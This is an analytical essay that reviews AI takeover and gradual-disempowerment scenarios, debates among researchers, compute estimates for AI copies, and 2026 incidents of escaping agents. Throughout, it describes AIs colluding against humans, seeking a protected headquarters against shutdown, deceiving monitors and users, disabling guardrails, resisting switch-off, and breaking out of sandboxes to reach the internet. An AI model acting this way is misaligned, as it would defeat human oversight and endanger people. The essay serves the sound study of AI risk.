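| The state taxes AI profits and pays citizens an income | A state that still answers to its citizens | Citizens need the state's money, while the state no longer needs their taxes |
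| The state regulates culture produced by AI | A state that people trust with control over speech | The government gains power over how citizens understand the world |
| Citizens get more direct power over the state | Citizens who can form sound opinions | Harmful cultural changes affect the government more directly |

Influence between these systems can also do harm from the start. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. An AI company could similarly use its profits to lobby against regulation and make automation popular, and the resulting policies could make it richer still. The company could do this by pursuing its commercial interests as other industries have, without a secret plan to take over the world.

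These connections could just as well work in people's favor. Davidson asks why three systems that begin in fairly good condition wouldn't keep one another that way. Voters who still have money and independent sources of information can defend their position before they lose either. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the feedback could easily go the other way, especially if people came to believe it was good to give AI power as quickly as possible. General reasoning can't settle this, because a feedback loop amplifies whatever change is already under way. The argument therefore needs a first push strong enough to overcome people's resistance. Kulveit and colleagues attribute that push mostly to competition between firms and between states, so the question is again how large the advantage is.

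### Tasks and decisions inside firms

The number of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much control they have given up, because a company can use AI in every department and still delegate only tasks. A purchasing department that asks an AI to compare suppliers has delegated a task. If the AI then places the order and nobody reviews it, the department has delegated a decision. The firm has lost control only if its managers can no longer judge such decisions or can't afford to reverse them.

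Early in 2025, Kulveit and colleagues judged that people had delegated only a small number of decisions to automated systems, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that individual humans still guided most economic activity. This was a general assessment, not a measurement. Delegating decisions does not require advanced AI, since trading algorithms have bought and sold without human approval for years.

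AI developers also delegate some decisions in their own work to AI. For example, they let an AI judge decide whether a coding model's solution earns a reward. These decisions are narrow, and engineers can check and overrule them. They are not evidence that AI systems set a company's strategy.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that bear more directly on their argument: the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labor and capital. A steep rise in the first two would be a much better sign of a developing production web than a rise in the number of firms using AI. Even these figures could understate AI's role, because a manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it is still recorded as the decision-maker.

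Existing safety tests are unlikely to detect gradual disempowerment, because it depends on what customers allow a model to do, which capability tests don't measure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats gradual and sudden loss of control as separate risks. Leading AI developers typically build their capability tests around sudden loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

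### Whether good advisers would prevent the loss

The main objection to both stories is that people would see the loss coming. An AI is aligned, in the simplest sense, if it tries to do what its user wants. If aligned AI systems run companies and advise governments, they should warn the people they work for and help them coordinate.

When Critch published the production web story, Christiano objected that an automated company loyal to its shareholders can grow and trade as efficiently as any other, and then give its shareholders the proceeds. Competition explains why companies produce so much, but not why the owners stop benefiting. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening.

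Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI executive to stop consulting it. At first the two meet regularly, but the board notices that the meetings slow the company down and asks the AI to do without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every other board does the same, though each wishes the rest would stop. Critch blames this failure to reach an agreement more than he blames any of the AI systems.

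He also thinks that small departures from what people want can add up. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. This comparison fits a company only if the departures compound and nobody corrects them. Boards that met once a year could interrupt the process, unless even an annual meeting was too expensive.

Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its owners satisfied while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of a misaligned system. On this view, the production web is a story about misalignment, and competition explains why people use the misaligned systems anyway. He also thought the cost of looking after people would be too small to decide the competition. In his example, the average owner reinvests 99 percent of their income and one person reinvests only 95 percent. He estimated that this person's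 share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which makes his case slightly stronger.

This changes how to read the market-share calculation. An automated firm might grow much faster than a firm run by humans. But for people to lose everything, an automated firm that ignores its owners must also outgrow an automated firm that serves them. The first advantage could be very large while the second is close to zero. Critch's story requires both to be large, and the only clear source he gives for the second is the time saved by not consulting people.

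Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that only a few governments would have to cooperate. They already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would know that they themselves were about to die. Critch still put the chance of extinction this century through a race between two or more cultures at 10 percent or more, compared with at most about 3 percent for a takeover by a single AI system or group. Shulman found such a race hard to imagine without a severe failure of alignment, but he acknowledged that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks.

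Davidson makes a similar case against *Gradual Disempowerment*. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They would want truthful AI advice and could get it, so he finds it hard to see how competition would take power from them against their will. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power among humans. He expects a gradual process to leave people time to respond.

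Kulveit questioned whether those few dozen people control their institutions as fully as Davidson supposes. If a government's AI systems serve the government as an institution, its officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. Kulveit compared the first case to the British monarchy, where officials still do many things in the king's name that he does not decide.

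Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their power quietly. The English executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power with those examples in mind. A similar history for AI would begin with violent takeovers in some countries, which is much closer to the stories that gradual disempowerment was supposed to replace.

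Another respondent conceded that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures. But leaders already have access to good advisers and often choose bad ones. Some leaders might also accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI systems take over. Even leaders who wanted an agreement would have to settle how to divide its benefits, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

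Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself. He imagined a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries, where customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Companies stop selling the more truthful systems and eventually come to believe what their own products tell them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely to be a major danger. AI systems have to be truthful wherever customers can check the results, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Companies could also keep truthful models for their own use.

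The objection is therefore strong against stories in which aligned AI leads to everyone's death, because the people in charge would have a clear warning, a powerful motive to prevent it and only a few others to negotiate with. The objection is weaker against a slow loss of influence, where nobody has to die and each leader can expect to remain comfortable for life. Davidson himself suggested that advisers might not give enough warning of such a loss.

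Honest advice gives the least protection to people who own no capital and hold no office. An adviser could tell them that their jobs will disappear and that the government will soon have less need of their taxes, but knowing this does little to prevent it unless they can still vote, strike or protest effectively. Davidson accepts that competition could leave power with a small elite even if nobody set out to seize it, and this part of the argument doesn't depend on AI systems being misaligned.

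## Many ordinary AIs acting together or failing together

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with roughly human skills could overthrow humanity if enough of them tried.

### Counting the copies

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies uses figures adapted from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the human brain to estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need. The number is so large because training a system takes far more computing than running one copy of it.

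Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system appears around 2036, that training it takes about 10^30 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and that running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second. The amount of computation used for training would then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. They could also earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, which could bring their number into the billions.

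Known training runs are much smaller. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Using Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one copy, that would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of one large company. Even the training figure is uncertain, because Epoch AI had to rely on xAI's often vague public statements.

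Karnofsky's assumed training run is 2,000 times larger than Grok 4's. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate developers would reach that size in less than five years. But Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. At the same price per operation, a run 2,000 times larger would cost nearly $1 trillion, so the trend can last that long only if computing becomes much cheaper or someone spends an extraordinary amount.

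The amount of compute assumed for running the AIs looks reasonable, though it may be too high. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. It compared tokens with human work in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But on software tasks that METR had timed, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a person's working day. The table applies the lowest and highest resulting compute estimates to Grok 4's training compute, assuming Grok 4 takes about as much compute to run as GPT-5.

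| Basis for the running cost | FLOP per second for one copy | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest tokens, human thinking speed | 8 × 10^11 | 19 million |
| Karnofsky's assumption | 10^14 | 160,000 |
| Most expensive tokens, most tokens per task | 1.7 × 10^14 | 95,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate was that OpenAI's hardware for running models could do the work of about 7 million people, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the models can do. Current models fall short of Karnofsky's copies, which can do anything a remote worker can. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work in November 2026, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that none met its standard for an employee.

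Large numbers of AI agents may therefore arrive before the ability does. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) base their estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper limit at nearly 2 billion if the agents use cheap models. Delays in building data centers could postpone this growth.

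These estimates cover the whole industry's hardware, while Karnofsky's 300 million copies run on a single developer's hardware. A population approaching the size he imagined could exist about a decade before 2036, but it would include many different models and belong to many companies. His argument then depends on whether AIs from competing companies would take the same side.

### What the copies would do with their numbers

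Karnofsky thinks the AIs' main difficulty is that people can switch off their servers. If the AIs' plan became obvious too early, governments could attack the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs therefore need what he calls a headquarters, a property where they can run servers and build equipment without anyone shutting them down. They get one partly by exploiting security holes and recruiting human allies. Since the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might not recognize the danger. AIs that already operated military drones could also defend a site themselves, or offer their help to a government in return for protection.

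At first, the AIs' headquarters only has to become dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today. Meanwhile it earns money, builds factories and develops weapons. When it attacks, AIs elsewhere help it. People can shut down the AIs they catch helping, but they then lose the work of their own servers and robots in the middle of a war.

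Extra AIs help most with work they can do separately. Millions of AIs can each look for profitable trades, but AIs developing weapons have to divide the research, coordinate it and combine the results, so 300 million copies would not necessarily invent weapons 300 times as fast as one million. Epoch AI published an analysis in July 2026 arguing that this kind of limit could hold back even millions of automated AI researchers.

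### Why the copies would take the same side

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity "for some weird reason" and leaves the reasons to later essays. In a footnote, he suggests that AIs could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to one another. Email would let them communicate, but they would also have to want the same outcome, recognize which other AIs want it, and keep the plan secret until they were ready.

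Copies of one model can act together more easily because they have the same weights and tend to respond in the same way to the same situation. But they may still have different aims. If each copy wants a high score on its own task, they want different things, just as two equally selfish people do. For the story to work, the copies must want the same outcome, such as AIs being in charge, regardless of which copy brings it about.

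A plan is also harder to keep secret when more AIs know about it. Suppose each AI that learns of the plan has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret is 37 percent with 1,000 AIs (0.999 to the power of 1,000) and about 0.005 percent with 10,000. A large conspiracy of AIs is therefore plausible only if their choices are strongly correlated. If the AIs are copies that all behave alike, for example, they may all stay silent, and the size of the group then matters much less.

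The balance-of-power objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky agrees that this is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about military technology, but says it doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. The outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. His reply is correct given that premise, but the objection is mostly a reason to doubt the premise. If one company's AIs would report or fight another's, humans wouldn't face their combined strength.

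Researchers now study collusion between AI agents, including agents that are supposed to compete (*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, 2026). Evidence of collusion in such settings would show that ordinary AIs can cooperate at someone else's expense, but not that they could form a lasting alliance against humanity. The most striking case outside a laboratory exercise, the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, involved hundreds of agents, but they all came from OpenAI.

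### Models that make the same mistakes

AIs can go wrong together by making the same mistakes, even without the kind of collusion studied in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with groups of ten AI agents that forecast the answers to 50 questions. When two agents ran on the same model, their errors had an average correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together.

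If every pair of N forecasters has errors with correlation ρ, then by a standard formula their average is as reliable as that of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more agents barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5. In the experiment, a market of ten honest agents did no better than a single agent working alone (67.6 percent correct versus 70.2 percent).

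The same problem could weaken the AI auditors in Christiano's factory story. If each auditor missed 10 percent of frauds, two independent auditors would both miss 1 percent, but two whose misses had a correlation of 0.68 would both miss about 7 percent. The forecasting experiment didn't test auditing, so the correlation between auditors could be higher or lower.

Models from different companies may still fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that the models learned from much of the same internet text and from similar human feedback, and that their designs are alike. The models had probably seen the answers to some questions in training, which complicates the comparison.

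Errors can also be highly correlated without any shared fault. Two forecasters who answer "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question have perfectly correlated errors, because they make the same error on every question. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that nobody can say models agree too much without first deciding how much independent models would agree. Whether they agree too much also depends on which models and questions the researcher includes.

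Firms may still have good reasons to choose the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. For instance, every bank might sensibly buy the most accurate model for assessing loans, and all of them would then misjudge the same borrowers.

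This evidence moderately supports stories in which AIs fail together. We can infer little from it about whether they would fight together, because two models can misjudge the same question without sharing a goal.

### A breakdown that nobody plans

In Part II of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a catastrophe that doesn't require the AIs to agree on a plan. Training tries many behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence and understands its situation would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to gain more of it.

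Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worries because influence is useful for many goals, while the goal developers intend is a much narrower target. On the other hand, training changes systems gradually, so a system might already do roughly the right thing before it becomes sophisticated enough for seeking influence to improve its score. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

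Influence-seeking systems could be difficult to remove because, if people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, these systems have a reason to seem honest. Christiano compares efforts to suppress them to an immune system, and argues that such efforts work only while the suppressors understand the systems better than the systems understand the suppressors. Once AIs are more sophisticated than people, other AIs have to do much of the detecting, and training could make those AIs seek influence as well. Part II therefore doesn't require superhuman hacking, but it does require systems that can deceive the people and AIs trying to detect them.

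At first, influence-seeking systems mostly make themselves useful. They provide services, earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might resist being switched off. Society can recover from these failures as long as most other systems keep working.

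The danger grows as people come to depend on automation. Eventually society could not recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave, because they may gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from continuing to serve people well. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or some other period of weakness.

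Such a shock could coordinate AI systems in place of the emails in Karnofsky's footnote. Many systems would notice it at about the same time, and each could stop cooperating because it expected the others to stop, much as depositors in a bank run withdraw their money because they expect others to. A system that misjudged the timing might still be the only one to misbehave, and people could then shut it down.

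Other systems would fail without having any harmful goal. The shock creates conditions that were absent from their training, and their mistakes make those conditions stranger, which causes more systems to fail. Frightened people make mistakes too. How far this spreads depends on how many further failures each failure causes. Suppose 10 systems fail at first. If each failure causes 0.5 more on average, the total is 20. If each causes 0.9 more, the total is 100. At 1 or above, the failures can continue until few vulnerable systems remain. A modest increase in systems' dependence on one another could therefore turn a local accident into a widespread one. Backup systems and manual controls could keep the average safely below 1.

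In Christiano's view, this collapse differs from an ordinary disaster, such as a blackout that engineers can repair, because people would have to rebuild among influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to remove. He also describes a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it. The leaders try to respond, but they depend on the same machines to do so.

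The research on correlated errors makes simultaneous accidental failures more believable, but it is not evidence that training produces systems that wait for a chance to gain influence.

### Harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a disaster that doesn't need influence-seeking systems either. It contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society over time until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The harms can come from criminals, governments and companies that use AI, as well as from faulty systems.

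Her example, set in 2040, is called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By then, deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent own over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

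Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People who no longer trust official information can't agree on what has happened, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

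The attack on three continents is an impressive feat of hacking, but the general hypothesis doesn't require it. A fragile enough society could collapse after a smaller shock, even one unrelated to AI. The hypothesis depends much more on the claims that the separate harms reinforce one another and that the collapse is permanent.

One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. That example shows how fast a crisis can spread, but it is weak evidence that recovery would be impossible. Another objection is that the interactions are too complex to predict. She responds by calling for closer monitoring and for simulations to test the hypothesis.

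Karnofsky is skeptical of this kind of story. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he calls unemployment, misinformation and injustice real concerns, but says that if they were the biggest dangers from AI, he would probably still be working to help people in low-income countries. He argues that civilization has survived world wars and drastic changes in how people live and communicate, apparently without coming very close to collapse. He thinks AI is different because it could be an opponent that wants to defeat humanity. Kasirzadeh's account does not depend on such an opponent, so she has to explain why this set of troubles would overwhelm a civilization that has already survived so much.

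Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes the danger worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it down. In their accounts, societies slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organize and resist. In the 2040 scenario, workers who had lost their jobs might elect governments that restricted automation long before the blackout.

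Resistance would not necessarily make the transition peaceful. Jedlička expects people will act on what they believe AI is about to do, whether or not they are right, just as depositors acting on a false rumor can bankrupt a sound bank. He thinks conflict over advanced AI could cause some of the most serious disruption, even before the technology arrives.

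## Why warnings do not stop deployment

In the fastest takeover stories, the AI becomes unstoppable soon after its release, so nobody learns from experience. In slower stories, AI systems cheat, steal or break down for years while people install more of them. Some of these are warning shots, meaning visible but limited failures that show a larger danger. Sammy Martin, who compared the assumptions behind seven takeover scenarios, pointed out that a slow story therefore needs a reason why so many people see the warnings and carry on.

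Stories with visible early disasters need a stronger explanation for why people keep deploying AI. Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* contains few such disasters, so profit is enough to explain continued use. In Part II, people deploy more automated companies even after some have robbed their customers. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people hear about each failure and fix it, but nobody reconsiders the decision to automate so much.

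### Repairs that work for a while

Martin's explanation depends on patchability, or how far people can correct misbehavior through case-by-case fixes. They have to notice a problem early and find a change that removes it. If that always works, they can correct each generation of AI until they have a safe one. If it hardly ever works, still fairly weak AI systems will cause accidents that nobody can fix, and Martin hopes people would then slow down.

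The middle case is the most dangerous. Fixes work on weaker systems, so people gain confidence and hand over more decisions. The fixes stop working only when the systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Martin calls the effect U-shaped because outcomes are better at both extremes than in the middle.

Suppose AI passes through ten levels of capability, and an unfixable failure is catastrophic from level 7 onward. At each lower level, an unfixable failure has a 40 percent chance of leading people to stop development for good. If patches never work, people get six such warnings before level 7, and the chance that they continue after all six is about 5 percent (0.6 to the sixth power). If patches work through level 6, people get no such warning before unfixable failures become catastrophic.

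| Patches work through | Unfixable failures before level 7 | Chance of catastrophe if each has a 40% chance of stopping development | Chance if each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level | 6 | 5% | 74% |
| Level 3 | 3 | 22% | 86% |
| Level 6 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Level 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows how much the argument depends on people's reactions. If people nearly always ignore unfixable failures, AI that nobody can patch is almost as dangerous as AI that people can patch for a while.

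Martin thinks developers are heading for the middle case unless they find better methods, because the best available approach trains AI to make results look good to human judges. But they may get lucky and find that the kinds of AI that are easiest to correct are also the most capable. Today's successful repairs, such as the removal of leaked answers from coding tasks in *Maco-RL*, are little help in telling the middle case from the safe one, because early repairs would work in both.

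Lawsen (2023), in *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, also expects people to feel reassured when patches work. Lawsen is pessimistic about slow stories mainly because people will find it very hard to tell what is happening. An AI that makes a progress report sound too optimistic has departed only slightly from its instructions, but that may be enough to make a worried manager doubt their own judgment. If AI systems are hiding their aims, the world may look even safer, because the small accidents stop.

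### Too many problems at once

People may also understand a warning but have no time to act on it. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Hobbhahn (2025) describes what he expects an AI catastrophe to look like if one happens, though he thinks AI could also go very well. He works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

In Hobbhahn's scenario, AI agents can work for several days without help. They regularly try to switch off guardrails that get in the way of a task, and they try to deceive their users. Developers catch many of these attempts, but others get through, and some accidents kill people. When asked why they still use such systems, developers admit that the agents sometimes misbehave but point out how well they write code. They compare the accidents to those of self-driving cars and argue that the benefits are greater. Hobbhahn thinks the developers would be right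 about their current systems. Critics are worried about the more capable successors, and no accident is large enough to settle the argument.

Moving from AI that transforms the economy to AI far beyond human ability then takes six months to three years. At least three companies are within six months of one another, and no government has a plan. War, an engineered pandemic, a seizure of power by a company or a country, and an AI that nobody controls all become serious possibilities at about the same time. Everyone behaves understandably under pressure and blames someone else for the race, until one of these dangers causes an irreversible catastrophe.

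Hobbhahn finds the scenario unsatisfying because he can't say which danger will come first. That uncertainty also makes the scenario hard to test, since almost any disaster would fit. But some of his assumptions are specific enough to check. He thought it extremely unlikely that any leading company would pause voluntarily. He also assumed that the United States would pass no major law on the safety of advanced AI, and that public dislike of AI would not turn into enough political pressure for drastic action.

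### Ordinary carelessness

People sometimes fail to prevent a disaster even when prevention is easy. Lawsen ranks five kinds of catastrophe, starting with the one that people should be most embarrassed to let happen:

1. Someone uses an AI model to plan a devastating attack because its developers never managed to block such requests.
2. A model that imitates people behaves like a dangerous one. Society has ignored earlier cases because they were harmless, such as Bing's Sydney threatening to break up a marriage.
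3. People give control to AI systems that they can judge only by short-term results, as in Christiano's and Critch's stories.
4. An AI with hidden aims behaves well through years of careful testing.
5. An AI improves so suddenly that safeguards which worked the day before become useless.

Lawsen is more forgiving of people near the end of the list, because they would have needed to act before they had strong evidence. At the top of the list, one careless person can be enough. If 100 people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a 99 percent chance of noticing the mistake in time, the chance that at least one misses it is about 63 percent. Similarly, when the danger is uncertain, the decision depends on the most optimistic person with the power to make it.

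Kendiukhov, in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, thinks most failure stories make humanity look too competent. They start from the question of whether a sufficiently intelligent AI could defeat a reasonably competent civilization, so they need a brilliant AI. He would rather ask whether a moderately intelligent AI could cause a catastrophe in a civilization that handles new technology badly.

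His examples come from real companies. A programming error at OpenAI reversed a reward signal, so training pushed a model toward the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The team was asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. At Meta, the director of alignment connected an AI agent to her own email and had to run to her computer to stop it from deleting messages. Another Meta employee followed bad advice from an internal agent, which temporarily gave staff access to data they had no permission to see.

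Kendiukhov imagines the same carelessness with higher stakes. A minister orders a company to turn off its safety filters because they hurt national industry. A company rejects a safety technique because it raises costs by 2 percent. People openly help an AI develop a dangerous virus because they find the work exciting or profitable. Some of the research appears in public blog posts, but those who object have no power to stop it.

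The real cases show that even specialists make elementary mistakes. They are weaker evidence that institutions fail to learn, because Kendiukhov selected them for their absurdity and does not count the mistakes that people prevented. A commenter on the post pointed out that incompetence may slow AI down. AI research depends on chip factories, working software and reliable data, so a clumsy disaster could wreck these before it killed everyone. Another commenter hoped for a damaging near-miss that would make organizations more careful. Kendiukhov shares that hope and thinks most futures in which humanity survives include something like it.

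### Nuclear weapons and fossil fuels

Martin compares AI with two earlier technologies whose dangers people recognized, one of which is nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from using nuclear weapons against each other. If they had treated them as people treat AI in the slow stories, they would have used them whenever they offered a temporary advantage and destroyed each other in the 1950s.

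The many nuclear near-misses of the Cold War may be reassuring. The researcher Anders Sandberg reasons that if near-misses often led to a war with no survivors, people alive today would probably find few near-misses in their history, especially from the years with the largest arsenals. The record shows roughly the opposite, so something seems to have kept near-misses from escalating.

Warnings would restrain AI deployment as they have restrained the use of nuclear weapons only if a smaller version of the disaster happened first, as it did at Hiroshima. The damage would also have to follow soon after the bad decision, and people would have to be sure beforehand that the decision would be catastrophic.

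Fossil fuels are the less encouraging comparison. Plausible evidence of climate change existed in the 1960s, but it is hard to imagine the whole world giving up coal and oil then, because the benefits were immediate while much of the damage came later and fell on other people. Lawsen also compares the slow AI stories to climate change, but considers the mistake with AI somewhat more forgivable, because people can reasonably dispute the danger from AI but can no longer reasonably dispute the link between carbon emissions and temperature.

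When an AI agent breaks into a company, the damage appears quickly and investigators can trace it to a developer, which gives that developer a reason to act. The loss of human influence in *Gradual Disempowerment* is much more like climate change, because the savings come first and no single firm bears the consequences. Warnings should therefore work better against sudden, traceable damage than against a gradual loss of influence.

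### Resistance to AI

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance, and starts with how people interpret AI. If the public blames AI for layoffs, AI companies will face the anger even if bad management caused the layoffs. Shared interpretations can then unite people around a common cause in unions, parties and protest movements.

New technology has often led to organized resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early equivalents in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to spoil training data and strikes over AI in the creative industries. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the Luddites were.

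He also expects people to organize in AI's defense. Workers and businesses that depend on the AI industry would want it to keep growing. Some people would become emotionally attached to AI companions, while others would push back because they felt that such systems restricted their freedom. The two groups could come into open conflict.

The conflict would take different forms in different countries. The European Union has strong worker protections, China's Communist Party closely controls companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that the whole world would follow the same path to disempowerment.

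He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development. A technological singularity is a breakthrough in AI itself. The social singularity could come first and prevent the technological one, so a prediction of runaway AI could turn out false because people believed it and stopped it from happening.

This is a good reason to reject any scenario in which nobody resists, but resistance can fail. The Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, as Jedlička says, and the machines spread anyway. He accepts that a government might suppress a revolt and make existing arrangements more secure. He also thinks society could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He does not say under what conditions resistance would succeed.

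The timing of resistance therefore matters a great deal. A strike works while employers still need workers, and a government is vulnerable while it still needs soldiers who could refuse an order. If people organize only after AI has removed those needs, the bad outcome described in *Gradual Disempowerment* can still happen, even if Jedlička is right about their anger.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

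In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents. It had meant to isolate them, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

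This was a warning shot by any reasonable definition, and several others followed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic then held back some of their work:

| Month in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
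| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This was the second time in about ten weeks that the company had lost control of its agents' access to the outside world, so whatever it repaired after July was not enough.

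OpenAI used the second pause to look for further weaknesses. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on October 1. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors.

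In a pilot review earlier in the year, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

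These events resemble the pattern in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which people repair each failure and then go back to work. But OpenAI stopped training while it made the repairs and searched for faults that had not yet caused harm. That is a better response than the slow stories usually assume. Whether it was good enough depends on how the same safeguards perform with more capable models.

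Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. This is stronger evidence against the assumption that companies ignore warnings. But the decision may have slowed OpenAI only briefly, since Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

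### Slowing down by choice

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is what we would expect from Critch's account of competitive pressure. But in September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

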